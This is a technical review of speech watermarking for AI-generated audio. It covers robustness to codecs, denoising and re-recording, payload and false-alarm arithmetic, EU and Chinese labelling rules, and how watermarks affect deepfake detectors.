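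Training a watermark to survive one codec doesn't necessarily help it survive another. A version of Juvela's mark trained only on Mimi was detectable in 97% of clips after Mimi but in 2% after SNAC. Repeated compression, which might happen when people forward a clip through several apps, makes marks harder to detect. Brulec and colleagues passed marked speech through EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second up to four times. They detected all of AudioSeal's marks after one pass, 39% after three and 11% after four.

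Training can prevent some of the damage. *CRAW* describes a version of Timbre trained with one neural codec, filters, noise and a simulated denoiser that deletes the quieter parts of the spectrum. Its F1 scores were 0.97 on the codec used in training, and 0.99 and 0.83 on two others. No rival scored above 0.25 on any of the three, equivalent to detecting about 15% of marked clips if false alarms stayed at 1%. CRAW scored 0.94 to 0.99 with the two denoisers, neither of which was used in training.

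CRAW also uses an old technique, repeating each of its 10 message bits three times, as Kim, Lee and Lee did with synchronisation codes. Repetition worked better than more elaborate error-correcting codes because neural codecs scatter errors fairly evenly across the message.

Brulec and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, place their marks in a neural codec's internal representation, which other codecs are more likely to preserve. Brulec and colleagues' DeltaMark was still detectable in 89% of clips after four passes through EnCodec. But with white noise at 20 dB, its detector found a mark in 15% of unmarked clips, which would be a serious fault for re-recorded speech. Wu and colleagues' mark kept 92% of its bits after EnCodec at 3 kilobits per second and 82% after speed changes of up to 20%, but only 54% after a codec called WavTokenizer.

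### Does software now matter more than the room?

In digital tests, a strong denoiser or an efficient neural codec makes the common watermarks almost undetectable, while simulated reverberation leaves most of them in place. But those simulations understate the damage in a real room. No usable message survived in Wen and colleagues' recordings at five metres, although they did not report whether the laptop suppressed noise.

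Which part of re-recording breaks the watermark depends on the app used. *CRAW* describes denoisers and codecs as routine in voice calls and video conferences. O'Reilly and colleagues are more cautious about neural codecs, and warn of what could happen if media platforms adopt them. If someone records across a room with a plain voice recorder, distance and noise are more likely to break the watermark. On a video call with strong noise suppression, the software could erase a watermark that had survived being played aloud in the room.

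Software damage is easier to reproduce during training, because a developer can run the same denoiser or codec millions of times. CRAW's results suggest that training against such damage works, but its published tests include neither reverberation nor playback. A watermark that withstands software may not withstand a room, since Juvela's survives most neural codecs but can still disappear in a simulated room.

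## Whether speech can carry a strong enough mark without audible damage

A louder watermark would survive more of the noise and distance that made most schemes fail in Wen and colleagues' playback test. How loud it can be before listeners notice it depends on the sound around it, and speech usually hides a watermark less well than music does.

### Why speech hides less than music

Speech hides a mark less well than a pop song, which fills much of the spectrum almost continuously. Speakers pause between phrases, and most of the energy in a voice lies in a few narrow bands called formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. Little sound covers a mark in the pauses or between those bands. A traditional telephone line also passes only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so a mark that has to survive a call can't use the rest of the spectrum.

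Speech sounds stay steady for only 20 to 30 milliseconds, less than half as long as musical sounds, according to Gaubitch's *The Complexities of Watermarking Audio Speech Signals* (2024).

Speech stays steady only for short periods, which limits the length of a mark. In *Robust spread spectrum speech watermarking using linear prediction and deep spectral shaping*, Looney and Gaubitch cut audio into blocks and slightly raise or lower the level of each frequency in a block to follow a pattern of +1s and −1s. A longer block fits a longer pattern, which is easier to detect. They tried blocks of 20 to 200 milliseconds on 200 spoken sentences. Longer blocks reduced detection errors but made the mark more audible, and when they weakened the mark to keep the quality constant, the errors increased again. In 144 music excerpts, block length did not affect the quality score.

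Speech can hold a watermark better than music, depending on the design. Dymarski and Markiewicz, in *Robust Audio Watermarks in Frequency Domain*, hid signatures in several pieces of music and one speech recording, then compressed them with an MPEG audio codec. The signature survived best in the speech and worst in a violin recording. They required marks in music to be inaudible, with an objective difference grade (ODG) above −0.2, but allowed slight distortions in spoken messages if they were not annoying.

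### The dialogue clip in the 2007 test

Xiang and Huang graded the sound quality of all four clips from their cable test.

| Clip | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise-to-mask ratio | ODG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flute | 29.97 dB | −22.6 dB | −0.05 |
| March | 23.67 dB | −16.3 dB | −0.19 |
| Drum | 21.67 dB | 15.9 dB | −3.91 |
| Dialogue | 15.63 dB | 4.2 dB | −3.77 |

The noise-to-mask ratio compares the mark with the loudest change that the audio should be able to hide, so a positive value suggests that listeners will hear the mark. Xiang and Huang's program was supposed to keep the objective difference grade (ODG) between 0 and −2, but the dialogue scored −3.77, close to −4, "very annoying". Its mark had about one thirty-seventh of the energy of the speech, nearly three times the recording industry's limit of one hundredth, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Xiang and Huang write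 that they kept every clip above 20 dB, but the value they report for the dialogue is lower.

They published no other scores, so the marks in the cable test may have been as loud as these. If so, the error-free result for the dialogue came from a mark that most people would notice. The evidence is limited to one dialogue clip and a software grade. The paper's only comment on how the marks sounded is that they were "not imperceptible", which may be a wording mistake.

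The embedding rule may explain the low grade, because it changes the relative loudness of segments about 12 milliseconds long in a band that contains the fundamental pitch of most adult voices. Such rapid changes could make a vowel sound rough.

### A mark below 345 Hz

Xiang and Huang use six wavelet splits, each of which halves the upper limit of the band that holds the mark. At a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, this leaves the mark below 345 Hz. A telephone line that carries nothing below 300 Hz would pass only the top 45 Hz of this band, or 13% of it. Many speech generators use lower sampling rates, which lower the band further. The mark would be below 188 Hz at 24 kHz and below 125 Hz at 16 kHz, so the telephone line would remove all of it.

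Xiang and Huang's own tests included two filters that removed frequencies below 200 Hz, and the mark did not survive either. One of them also removed everything above 9,000 Hz, but a filter that removed only those high frequencies produced no errors, so their loss can't have caused the failure. Telephone lines remove more of the low frequencies than these filters did, and many laptop and phone loudspeakers are already weak at 200 Hz.

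Using fewer splits would raise the band's upper limit, to 2,756 Hz with three splits, for example. But Xiang and Huang report that the number of splits determines the mark's robustness, and that a more robust mark has a smaller payload and causes more audible damage. A designer who widened the band to get the mark through a telephone would therefore lose some of the noise resistance that produced the good cable result.

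### Hiding data in hiss

Engineers working on air traffic control instead used a property of speech that music mostly lacks. Pilots identify themselves by call sign over analogue radio, and a controller who mishears one may give instructions to the wrong aircraft. In *Noise Robust Speech Watermarking with Bit Synchronisation for the Aeronautical Radio*, Hofbauer and Hering (2007) wanted to hide an identifier of up to 36 bits in the pilot's voice and deliver it within about a second.

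Their method uses linear prediction, which estimates each sample s(n) from the ten before it:

s(n) = e(n) + Σ aₖ · s(n − k)

The coefficients aₖ describe the resonances of the vocal tract, and e(n), the excitation, is whatever the prediction misses. In vowels, the excitation is a train of pulses from the vocal cords. In unvoiced sounds such as "s" and "f", it resembles random noise, and listeners do not notice if other noise of the same loudness replaces it. The embedder therefore substitutes

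ê(n) = g(n) · d(n)

where g is the loudness of the original excitation and each d is +1 or −1, according to the message. The detector repeats the prediction and reads the signs.

Hofbauer and Hering achieved a very high payload by storing one bit in each unvoiced sample. In a 5.7-second test recording at 8 kHz, they used 12,527 of 45,800 samples, which gave 2,188 bits per second. Spreading each bit over seven samples made the data more resistant to noise but reduced the rate to 312 bits per second. They describe the change to the voice as audible but not disturbing, without a formal listening test. To withstand more radio noise, they could also add the data as background hiss. At 20 dB below the speech, the hiss was clearly audible, though noise on the radio channel would partly cover it.

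Hofbauer, Kubin and Kleijn, in *Speech Watermarking for Analog Flat-Fading Bandpass Channels* (2009), moved the data into part of the telephone-width band so that filtering at the edges would not remove it. They embedded 450 bits per second and added a detector that adapts to the channel and corrects for its filtering. *Speech Watermarking and Air Traffic Control* (Hofbauer, 2009) reports about 500 bits per second, along with tests that use measurements from real radio channels. *A subband excitation substitute based scheme for narrowband speech watermarking* describes a similar replacement in one band, which carries up to 400 bits per second and is hard to hear.

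These rates are more than ten times Xiang and Huang's, but they depend on conditions that a re-recorded voice message rarely meets. Aircraft radio uses no speech codec, so Hofbauer and Hering could hide data in details that listeners ignore. They note that a codec would normally remove such details, and most phone calls and voice messages pass through one.

A room also changes some frequencies more than others, unlike the "flat fading" in the 2009 title, which strengthens or weakens all frequencies together. At a sampling rate of 8 kHz, reverberation that lasts 0.6 seconds spreads each sample over the next 4,800. The adaptive detector might correct for some of this, but the radio tests did not include rooms.

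The payload also depends on the words spoken. About a third of English speech is unvoiced, but "We were away a year ago" has no unvoiced sounds. Hofbauer and Hering's embedder also uses pauses, but the data in a pause is as quiet as the pause itself, so a fan in the room could drown it out.

### Marks shaped for a telephone call

Looney and Gaubitch designed their mark for call centres. It has 63 elements, each 50 Hz wide, between 500 and 3,650 Hz, so a phone line that stops at 3,400 Hz removes only the top five. They weaken the mark at the formants, the strongest frequencies in speech, because changing these damages the voice. Designers of music watermarks often put the mark in the strongest frequencies instead, because it is most likely to survive there.

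They measured the benefit with PESQ, software that predicts how listeners would rate speech, with a maximum score of about 4.5. At the same strength setting, the change raised the score from 3.50 to 4.07. They then set both versions to a PESQ of 4.4, added noise at 20 dB and reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz. The change lowered the equal error rate from 5.5% to 1.7%. With more noise, at 15 dB, the rate fell from 8.2% to 5.9%, a smaller improvement.

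A small neural network improved detection further. On one 20-millisecond block at the lower sampling rate, the equal error rate was 28% for the conventional detector and 22% for the network. With 30 blocks combined, or 0.6 seconds of speech, the network's error rate was 98% lower than the conventional detector's. With a stronger mark and Opus compression at 8 kilobits per second, it was 86% lower. This suggests that a short voice message has enough speech for a yes-or-no mark. Looney and Gaubitch did not play the speech aloud, though they list loudspeakers and microphones among the causes of damage in real calls.

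Carrying a message is harder. Rabhi and colleagues report PESQ scores above 4.2 for their telephone watermark. In clean speech, their detector read 92% of bits with the watermark at its default strength and 98% at full strength, but full strength reduced sound quality.

### A mark that resembles speech

*Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the view that a mark can be much stronger if it sounds like the voice that hides it. The embedder runs the speech through the encoder of a neural codec, adds a 16-bit message to the resulting code and decodes it. The output is a slightly altered copy of the same voice. A second network blends the copy x′ with the original x, choosing a weight α for each moment and frequency:

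marked = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

Li and colleagues train the system to put the mark where someone is speaking. They call these regions "voiced", but their labels include all speech, even unvoiced sounds such as "s". The design therefore avoids the pauses that Hofbauer and Hering's embedder uses.

They tested the mark on 600 recordings averaging about six seconds. The signal-to-noise ratio was 12 dB, lower than in Xiang and Huang's dialogue clip, and the change to the audio had about 35 times as much energy as AudioSeal's. Some of that energy comes from the codec's imperfect copy of the speech and carries no message. Yet 20 listeners, comparing ten samples for each method, found the marked speech about as hard to distinguish from the original as speech marked by AudioSeal or WavMark.

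The quality scores conflict. The marked speech scored 4.44 on ViSQOL, which predicts a listener's rating from 1 to 5, and this was the second-highest score of the six methods. On PESQ it scored 3.03, compared with 4.37 for AudioSeal. The listening test is more direct evidence, but with 200 judgements per method its margin of error is about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a slight audible difference.

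Keeping the mark out of silence improved both quality and robustness. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the training that does this, bit accuracy across all their tests fell from 98% to 84%, and the PESQ quality score fell from 3.03 to 1.89. The complete system recovered 99% of bits after added noise and 94% after a speed change. AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre were close to chance in both cases, and they also withstood neural codecs much less well. The tests included an echo but no room responses or loudspeaker playback.

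| Method | Payload | Where the mark lies | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Huang | 28.7 bits per second | Below 345 Hz | ODG −3.77 on dialogue |
| Hofbauer and Hering | 312 or 2,188 bits per second | Unvoiced sounds and pauses, below 4 kHz | Audible but not disturbing, by informal listening |
| Looney and Gaubitch | Yes or no | 500 to 3,650 Hz | PESQ 4.07 at one strength setting |
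| Rabhi and colleagues | 25 bits per second | Telephone speech, below 4 kHz | PESQ above 4.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 16 bits per clip | Wherever someone is speaking | PESQ 3.03; close to chance in a listening test |

### What fits into a three-second message

Xiang and Huang's scheme carries 28.7 bits per second, so it can put 86 bits into the three-second clip "Please make the transfer before noon". One 31-bit synchronisation code leaves 55 bits for the message, and a second, for measuring the stretch, would leave 24. Repeating every message bit three times and taking a majority vote would reduce those to 18 and 8 bits.

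The table shows how often the whole message would arrive intact if errors were independent and the detector had found the codes. The 4% error rate is the one He and colleagues measured after re-recording with another scheme, and 13% is Xiang and Huang's result with the longer artificial echo.

| Use of the 86 bits | Message bits | Intact at 4% errors | Intact at 13% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code, message once | 55 | 11% | Below 0.1% |
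| One code, message three times | 18 | 92% | 43% |
| Two codes, message once | 24 | 38% | 4% |
| Two codes, message three times | 8 | 96% | 68% |

With one synchronisation code and each identifier bit repeated three times, the clip could carry any of about 262,000 identifiers. Adding a second code would reduce that to 256. Kim, Lee and Lee proposed repeating each bit of the synchronisation code three times too, but that would take 93 bits for the code alone, more than the 86 the clip can hold. A half-second pause would put about 14 of those 86 bits at risk.

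These figures assume a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz. Each bit occupies 1,536 samples, so the clip would hold 46 bits at 24 kHz and only 31 at 16 kHz. An embedder could avoid the lower capacity by first converting the speech to 44.1 kHz.

They also assume a mark as loud as the one in the dialogue clip. Meeting the industry's 20 dB limit would mean cutting its amplitude by about 40%. If random noise causes the errors, a detector can compensate by averaging over more speech, but the amount needed grows with the square of the reduction factor. Each bit would need about 2.7 times as much speech, which leaves 31 bits in three seconds, just enough for the synchronisation code. Matching the flute's 30 dB would leave three bits. These estimates are rough because a mark that follows the voice more closely could be louder without being more noticeable.

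Other ways to synchronise also use up time. In *Informed Algorithms for Watermark and Synchronization Signal Embedding in Audio Signal* (2012), Dymarski and Markiewicz hide two quiet tones, at 689 and 732 Hz, and use their phases to locate the mark. The basic version needs at least three seconds of audio, which is as long as the whole example message. When they adjusted the tones to suit the music, they could locate the mark in one song from 1.2 seconds of audio.

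Neural schemes fit more bits into a short clip. *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* (2024) reports tests with 32 bits in one second of speech, while the conventional program audiowmark could hardly mark clips that short. Liu and colleagues read more than 97% of bits at 1,000 bits per second with VocBulwark, which puts the mark inside the vocoder. At that rate the three-second clip would hold 3,000 bits, but this was a digital test, and far fewer bits would be readable after the clip was played and re-recorded in a room.

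A cryptographic signature needs that kind of capacity. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) hide a signed message in genuine speech so that anyone with the public key can check its source. The signature alone is 512 bits, and the message and error correction bring the total to 1,160. They used ten-second clips and skipped 152 files that were too short. The marked speech had a PESQ of 3.02, and at least 97.5% of signatures could still be verified after each kind of compression, filtering or cropping. The tests did not include noise or playback. At Xiang and Huang's rate, the same payload would take 40 seconds of speech.

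In Dymarski and Markiewicz's room tests, a mark that carried less data could be detected from farther away. They played six pieces of music in an office and recorded them with a microphone in three positions. Their 43-bit-per-second mark was readable only at 30 centimetres, with a clear path from the loudspeaker. A second version repeated one of 32 signatures, equivalent to five bits, about 43 times a second. The detector recognised the signature within half a second at 50 centimetres, even without a direct path. At three metres, again without a direct path, it recognised the signature in only two of the six pieces, after a few seconds and with the mark at its strongest.

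## How much survival a claim about origin needs

A re-recorded clip can keep enough of its watermark to show that a machine made the voice, but not enough to show which customer generated it. Researchers may say a watermark survived if it can still show either one.

### Finding a mark and reading its message

Suppose a detector reads 93% of a mark's bits correctly after re-recording, roughly what DeAR achieved at half a metre and at one metre. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 16 bits of a message are right is

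0.93¹⁶ = 0.31

so more than two-thirds of the messages contain an error. A single wrong bit can turn one customer's number into another's.

Showing that a mark is present requires much less of it to survive. Suppose a company puts the same 100 bits into all its speech, and the investigator knows them. Unmarked audio matches about 50 of them by chance, and random bits match 74 or more only about once in 1.2 million tries. The damaged mark matches 93 on average, so it almost always meets a threshold of 74. Even at 80% bit accuracy, about 94% of marks would meet it.

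| Rule for accepting a mark | Marks accepted at 93% bit accuracy | False alarms in random bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits match | 31% | 1 in 65,536 |
| At least 14 of 16 match | 90% | 1 in 478 |
| At least 74 of 100 match | Almost 100% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| All 100 bits match | 0.07% | Practically none |

A long mark can also identify a customer with some bits wrong if the detector picks the closest registered identifier, as AudioSeal's does. If a company has registered a million random 100-bit identifiers, each comparison adds a chance of a false match. Raising the threshold from 74 to 85 matching bits keeps the overall risk below one in a million, and more than 99% of marks would still pass at 93% bit accuracy. But 100 bits take 3.5 seconds of speech at Xiang and Huang's rate, even without a synchronisation code.

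Repeating a short message is another way to gather evidence. Juvela tested WavMark with the same code in every second of speech and averaged the detector's estimates for each bit over the whole clip. Averaging reduces random errors, but a three-second clip has only three copies to average.

### What an average can hide

An average bit accuracy of 93% can come from very different results. Every clip might keep 93% of its bits, or 86% of the clips might keep all of their bits while the bits read from the other 14% are no more accurate than guesses.

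| Result | Every clip at 93% | 86% of clips perfect, 14% lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit messages read in full | 31% | 86% |
| 100-bit marks detected | Almost 100% | 86% |

When errors are concentrated in a few clips rather than spread evenly, more messages arrive intact but the detector misses more marks. The errors in Rabhi and colleagues' telephone messages were closer to this pattern. An investigator therefore needs to know how many clips failed as well as the average accuracy.

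An average can also combine recordings with very different error rates. Xiang and Huang measured an average bit error rate of 16.75% without synchronisation codes, but the rate was 4% for the dialogue and 24% for the flute. If bit errors were independent, about a quarter of the dialogue's 32-bit messages would be intact and almost none of the flute's.

### False alarms at scale

An exact 16-bit match occurs by chance once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) tries. That is a small risk for an investigator who checks one clip at one known position. A platform that made a million such checks would get about 15 false matches. If its detector searched 20 positions per second, as WavMark's does, a million ten-second clips would require 200 million tries and produce about 3,050 false matches.

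These figures assume that unmarked audio produces random bits, but WavMark's detector outputs more zeros than ones. If each bit came out as a zero 62% of the time, in line with San Roman and colleagues' measurements, a pattern of 16 zeros would appear about once in 2,100 tries, 31 times as often as if zeros and ones were equally likely. A customer whose identifier consisted mostly of zeros would be falsely accused more often than others.

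Xiang and Huang's 31-bit synchronisation code has a false-match rate of about 1 in 10,400 per position, six times the rate for an exact 16-bit match, because their detector accepts up to five errors. Accepting eight would raise the rate to about 1 in 190. (Their table gives the values for seven and eight errors the wrong way round.)

A detector that checked a recording every 64 samples would test 689 positions per second at 44.1 kHz. At Xiang and Huang's rate, it would find a false code in unmarked audio about every 15 seconds. They report no false codes in their cable test, but all their clips were watermarked throughout, so the test shows little about unmarked speech.

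Searching many positions for a mark is less of a problem when the mark is long. Testing a 100-bit mark at 5,000 positions would raise the false-alarm rate from one in 1.2 million to as much as one in 240. Requiring 81 matching bits instead of 74 would bring the rate back below one in a million, and a mark with 93% of its bits intact would still pass almost every time.

A search also raises the false-alarm rate of detectors that produce a score instead of counting bits. The Redwing detector of Lee and colleagues tries five frame offsets and keeps the highest score. If scores from unmarked speech follow a bell curve, a single score exceeds 2.33 about once in 100 clips. To keep that rate for the highest of five independent scores, the threshold must rise to 2.88, which is close to the 2.94 that Lee and colleagues got from unmarked speech.

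A theoretical false-positive rate can also be badly wrong. Lee and colleagues excluded a rival scheme, HiPT, from their comparison because it flagged almost all unmarked answers at a threshold that should have flagged 1% of them. HiPT's developers confirmed the result.

Even an actual false-alarm rate of 1%, the level that Lee, O'Reilly, Juvela and their colleagues used in their tests, is too high for a platform. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which 1,000 carry a mark, and its detector finds 900 of those. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,990 unmarked clips, so only about one flagged clip in 12 carries a mark. At a rate of one in a million, it would flag about one unmarked clip. Juvela's test set of 1,000 clips is far too small to confirm such a low rate, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be 0.3%.

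### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The article sets no error rate and does not mention re-recording.

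The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law (DLA Piper, 2026). That period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

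The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to complying with the Act, written by six independent experts. Unlike the Act, it mentions re-recording, listing "audio playback and recording" among the ordinary operations that marks should survive, along with noise removal, voice enhancement, compression, pitch shifting and time stretching. Companies that sign the Code must test their marks under conditions that represent real use.

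The code does not specify a distance, a type of room, a clip length or a maximum error rate. Under it, marks need to be robust only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. A company whose mark fails at five metres could point out that all nine schemes in Wen and colleagues' test also failed at that distance. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page on the code in June, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were still to assess whether the code is adequate.

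For audio files, the code generally requires both signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, and its standard applies to the two together. Re-recording removes the metadata, so the watermark must meet the standard alone. Companies may also keep fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of their output that they can search for a match even after someone has altered a clip. A fingerprint needs no hidden signal, so it might identify re-recorded speech after the watermark is lost. But Bontcheva and colleagues treat fingerprints as an optional supplement and warn about privacy, security and cost.

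If the public may encounter a company's synthetic speech, the code also requires the company to give the public access to its detector, usually free of charge. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still find older marks. This partly answers Wen and colleagues' concern about audio already in circulation.

An investigator often does not know which company's detector to try, and running many of them increases false alarms. If 50 independent detectors each flagged 1% of unmarked clips, about 39% of unmarked clips would set off at least one. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. A signpost would reduce the number of checks, but it would also have to survive playback and re-recording.

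Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes. For audio-only deepfakes, the code asks for a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. Re-recording preserves the disclaimer as well as it preserves the rest of the speech. But a bystander who starts recording a few seconds late will miss it, and a scammer has no reason to include it.

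China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, also require labels for both people and machines. Synthetic speech that could mislead the public must include an audible notice, and the file's metadata must identify it as generated. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, and they don't mention re-recording. A phone recording of the speech played aloud could keep the audible notice but would lose the required metadata.

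### What a missing mark means

A missing watermark does not prove that a person was speaking. Some generators add no mark, and people who run an open-source generator can often switch off the marking step. The investigator may also have used the wrong company's detector.

Suppose an investigator receives 1,000 re-recorded clips, half of them synthetic. Generators that add watermarks produced 300 of the 500 synthetic clips, and the detector finds 90% of those marks. That leaves 730 clips without a detected mark, of which 230, or 32%, are synthetic. If every watermark survived re-recording, 200 of the 700 remaining clips, or 29%, would be synthetic. Perfect survival would make a missing mark only slightly better evidence that a clip is real, because most of the missed fakes never had a mark. Scammers who know about watermarks can make the problem worse by choosing a generator that doesn't add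 them.

A detected mark indicates that the audio passed through a particular embedder, but the words may be true and the speaker may have agreed to the use of their voice. Anyone with a public embedder such as AudioSeal's can also add a mark to a genuine recording. Bontcheva and colleagues include copying marks among the attacks companies should test against.

### Marking genuine callers

Another approach is to mark genuine speech, so that a missing mark serves as a warning. The ultrasound system of Hao and colleagues, released in November 2026, does this during a live call by checking that the caller's speech matches their mouth movements, and it requires the app on both phones.

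Hao and colleagues tested the system with two-second samples of genuine speech and several kinds of attack. In the strongest attack, they paired replayed or synthetic speech with the mouth movements of another person saying the same sentence.

| What the detector received | Accepted as a genuine caller |
|---|---|
| Genuine speech, undamaged | 93% |
| Replayed or synthetic speech without ultrasound | 1% |
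| Replayed or synthetic speech with unrelated movements | 0% |
| Synthetic speech with matching movements by another person | 30% |
| Replayed speech with matching movements by another person | 37% |
| Genuine speech after AAC compression | 1% |

The detector accepted an average of 12% of samples across the attacks, but the strongest attack, in which a scammer mouths the words, would succeed about one time in three. In another test, Hao and colleagues replayed speech that already carried a genuine mark and marked it again with matching movements. The detector accepted 46% of these samples. They suggest adding a fresh code to each call to prevent this.

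The ultrasound system did much better than ordinary deepfake detectors when only part of a clip was fake. Hao and colleagues replaced half of each genuine sample with synthetic speech but kept the original ultrasound. Three detectors that analyse only the audible speech accepted 91% to 100% of these samples as genuine, while the ultrasound system accepted 26%.

Compression is a more serious weakness because it makes the detector reject genuine callers. With Opus, a common codec for calls, at 96 kilobits per second, the detector accepted 97% of genuine samples and 20% of those it should have rejected. At 48 kilobits per second, it accepted only 8% of genuine samples and 50% of those it should have rejected, so it was more likely to accept an impostor than a genuine caller.

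Checking during the call avoids the re-recording problem, but it does not help an investigator who receives only a recording. It also depends on wide adoption, because until most genuine callers use the app, a call without a mark will usually come from someone who has not installed it.

### Effects on deepfake detectors

An investigator who finds no watermark may turn to a deepfake detector, which looks for traces of synthesis. Watermarks can interfere with these detectors. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus trained two copies of the same detector, one on ordinary data and one on data in which only the synthetic speech had watermarks. The second copy learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a fake.

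This shortcut made the detector less accurate on unfamiliar data. It also meant the detector could accept synthetic speech as genuine once the watermark was gone, and reject genuine speech as fake if someone added one. Adding watermarks to genuine speech raised the equal error rate from 16% to 75%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Müller and Debus also got a commercial detection service to classify real speech as fake by adding a watermark.

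Re-recording could accidentally cause the first error. If playback erases a watermark, a deepfake detector that relies on it may also miss the fake. The watermark check and the detector would then both fail, and an investigator who treated them as independent evidence would be too confident that the speaker was human. When both tests indicate a fake, both results may also depend on the same watermark.

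Müller and Debus removed the shortcut by retraining the detector with watermarks on both genuine and synthetic speech. A marked clip was then no more likely to be fake than an unmarked one, so the detector had to rely on other evidence.

Watermarks can still cause errors when they appear equally often in genuine and fake speech. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, watermarked both and tested a detector trained on unmarked audio. Its equal error rate was 7.32% on unmarked clips. When three-quarters of the clips were marked, the rate rose to 7.46% for AudioSeal, 8.18% for Timbre, 9.06% for RobustDNN and 9.90% for WavMark. These increases are far smaller than the increase Müller and Debus found, presumably because this detector had not learned to associate watermarks with fakes.

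Retraining did not always help. When Zhang and colleagues retrained three detectors on data with watermarks on half the clips, one detector's error rate on a collection of unmarked speech rose from below 1% to 3.84%. They then developed a method that changes only the detector's middle layers and keeps its outputs close to the original's. On a collection of real-world deepfakes with watermarks from the training data on three-quarters of the clips, this method reduced the error rate from 8.46% to 7.92%. With watermarks that were not in the training data, it raised the error rate from 13.41% to 14.78%. A deepfake detector may therefore need retraining whenever a widely used generator adopts a different watermark.
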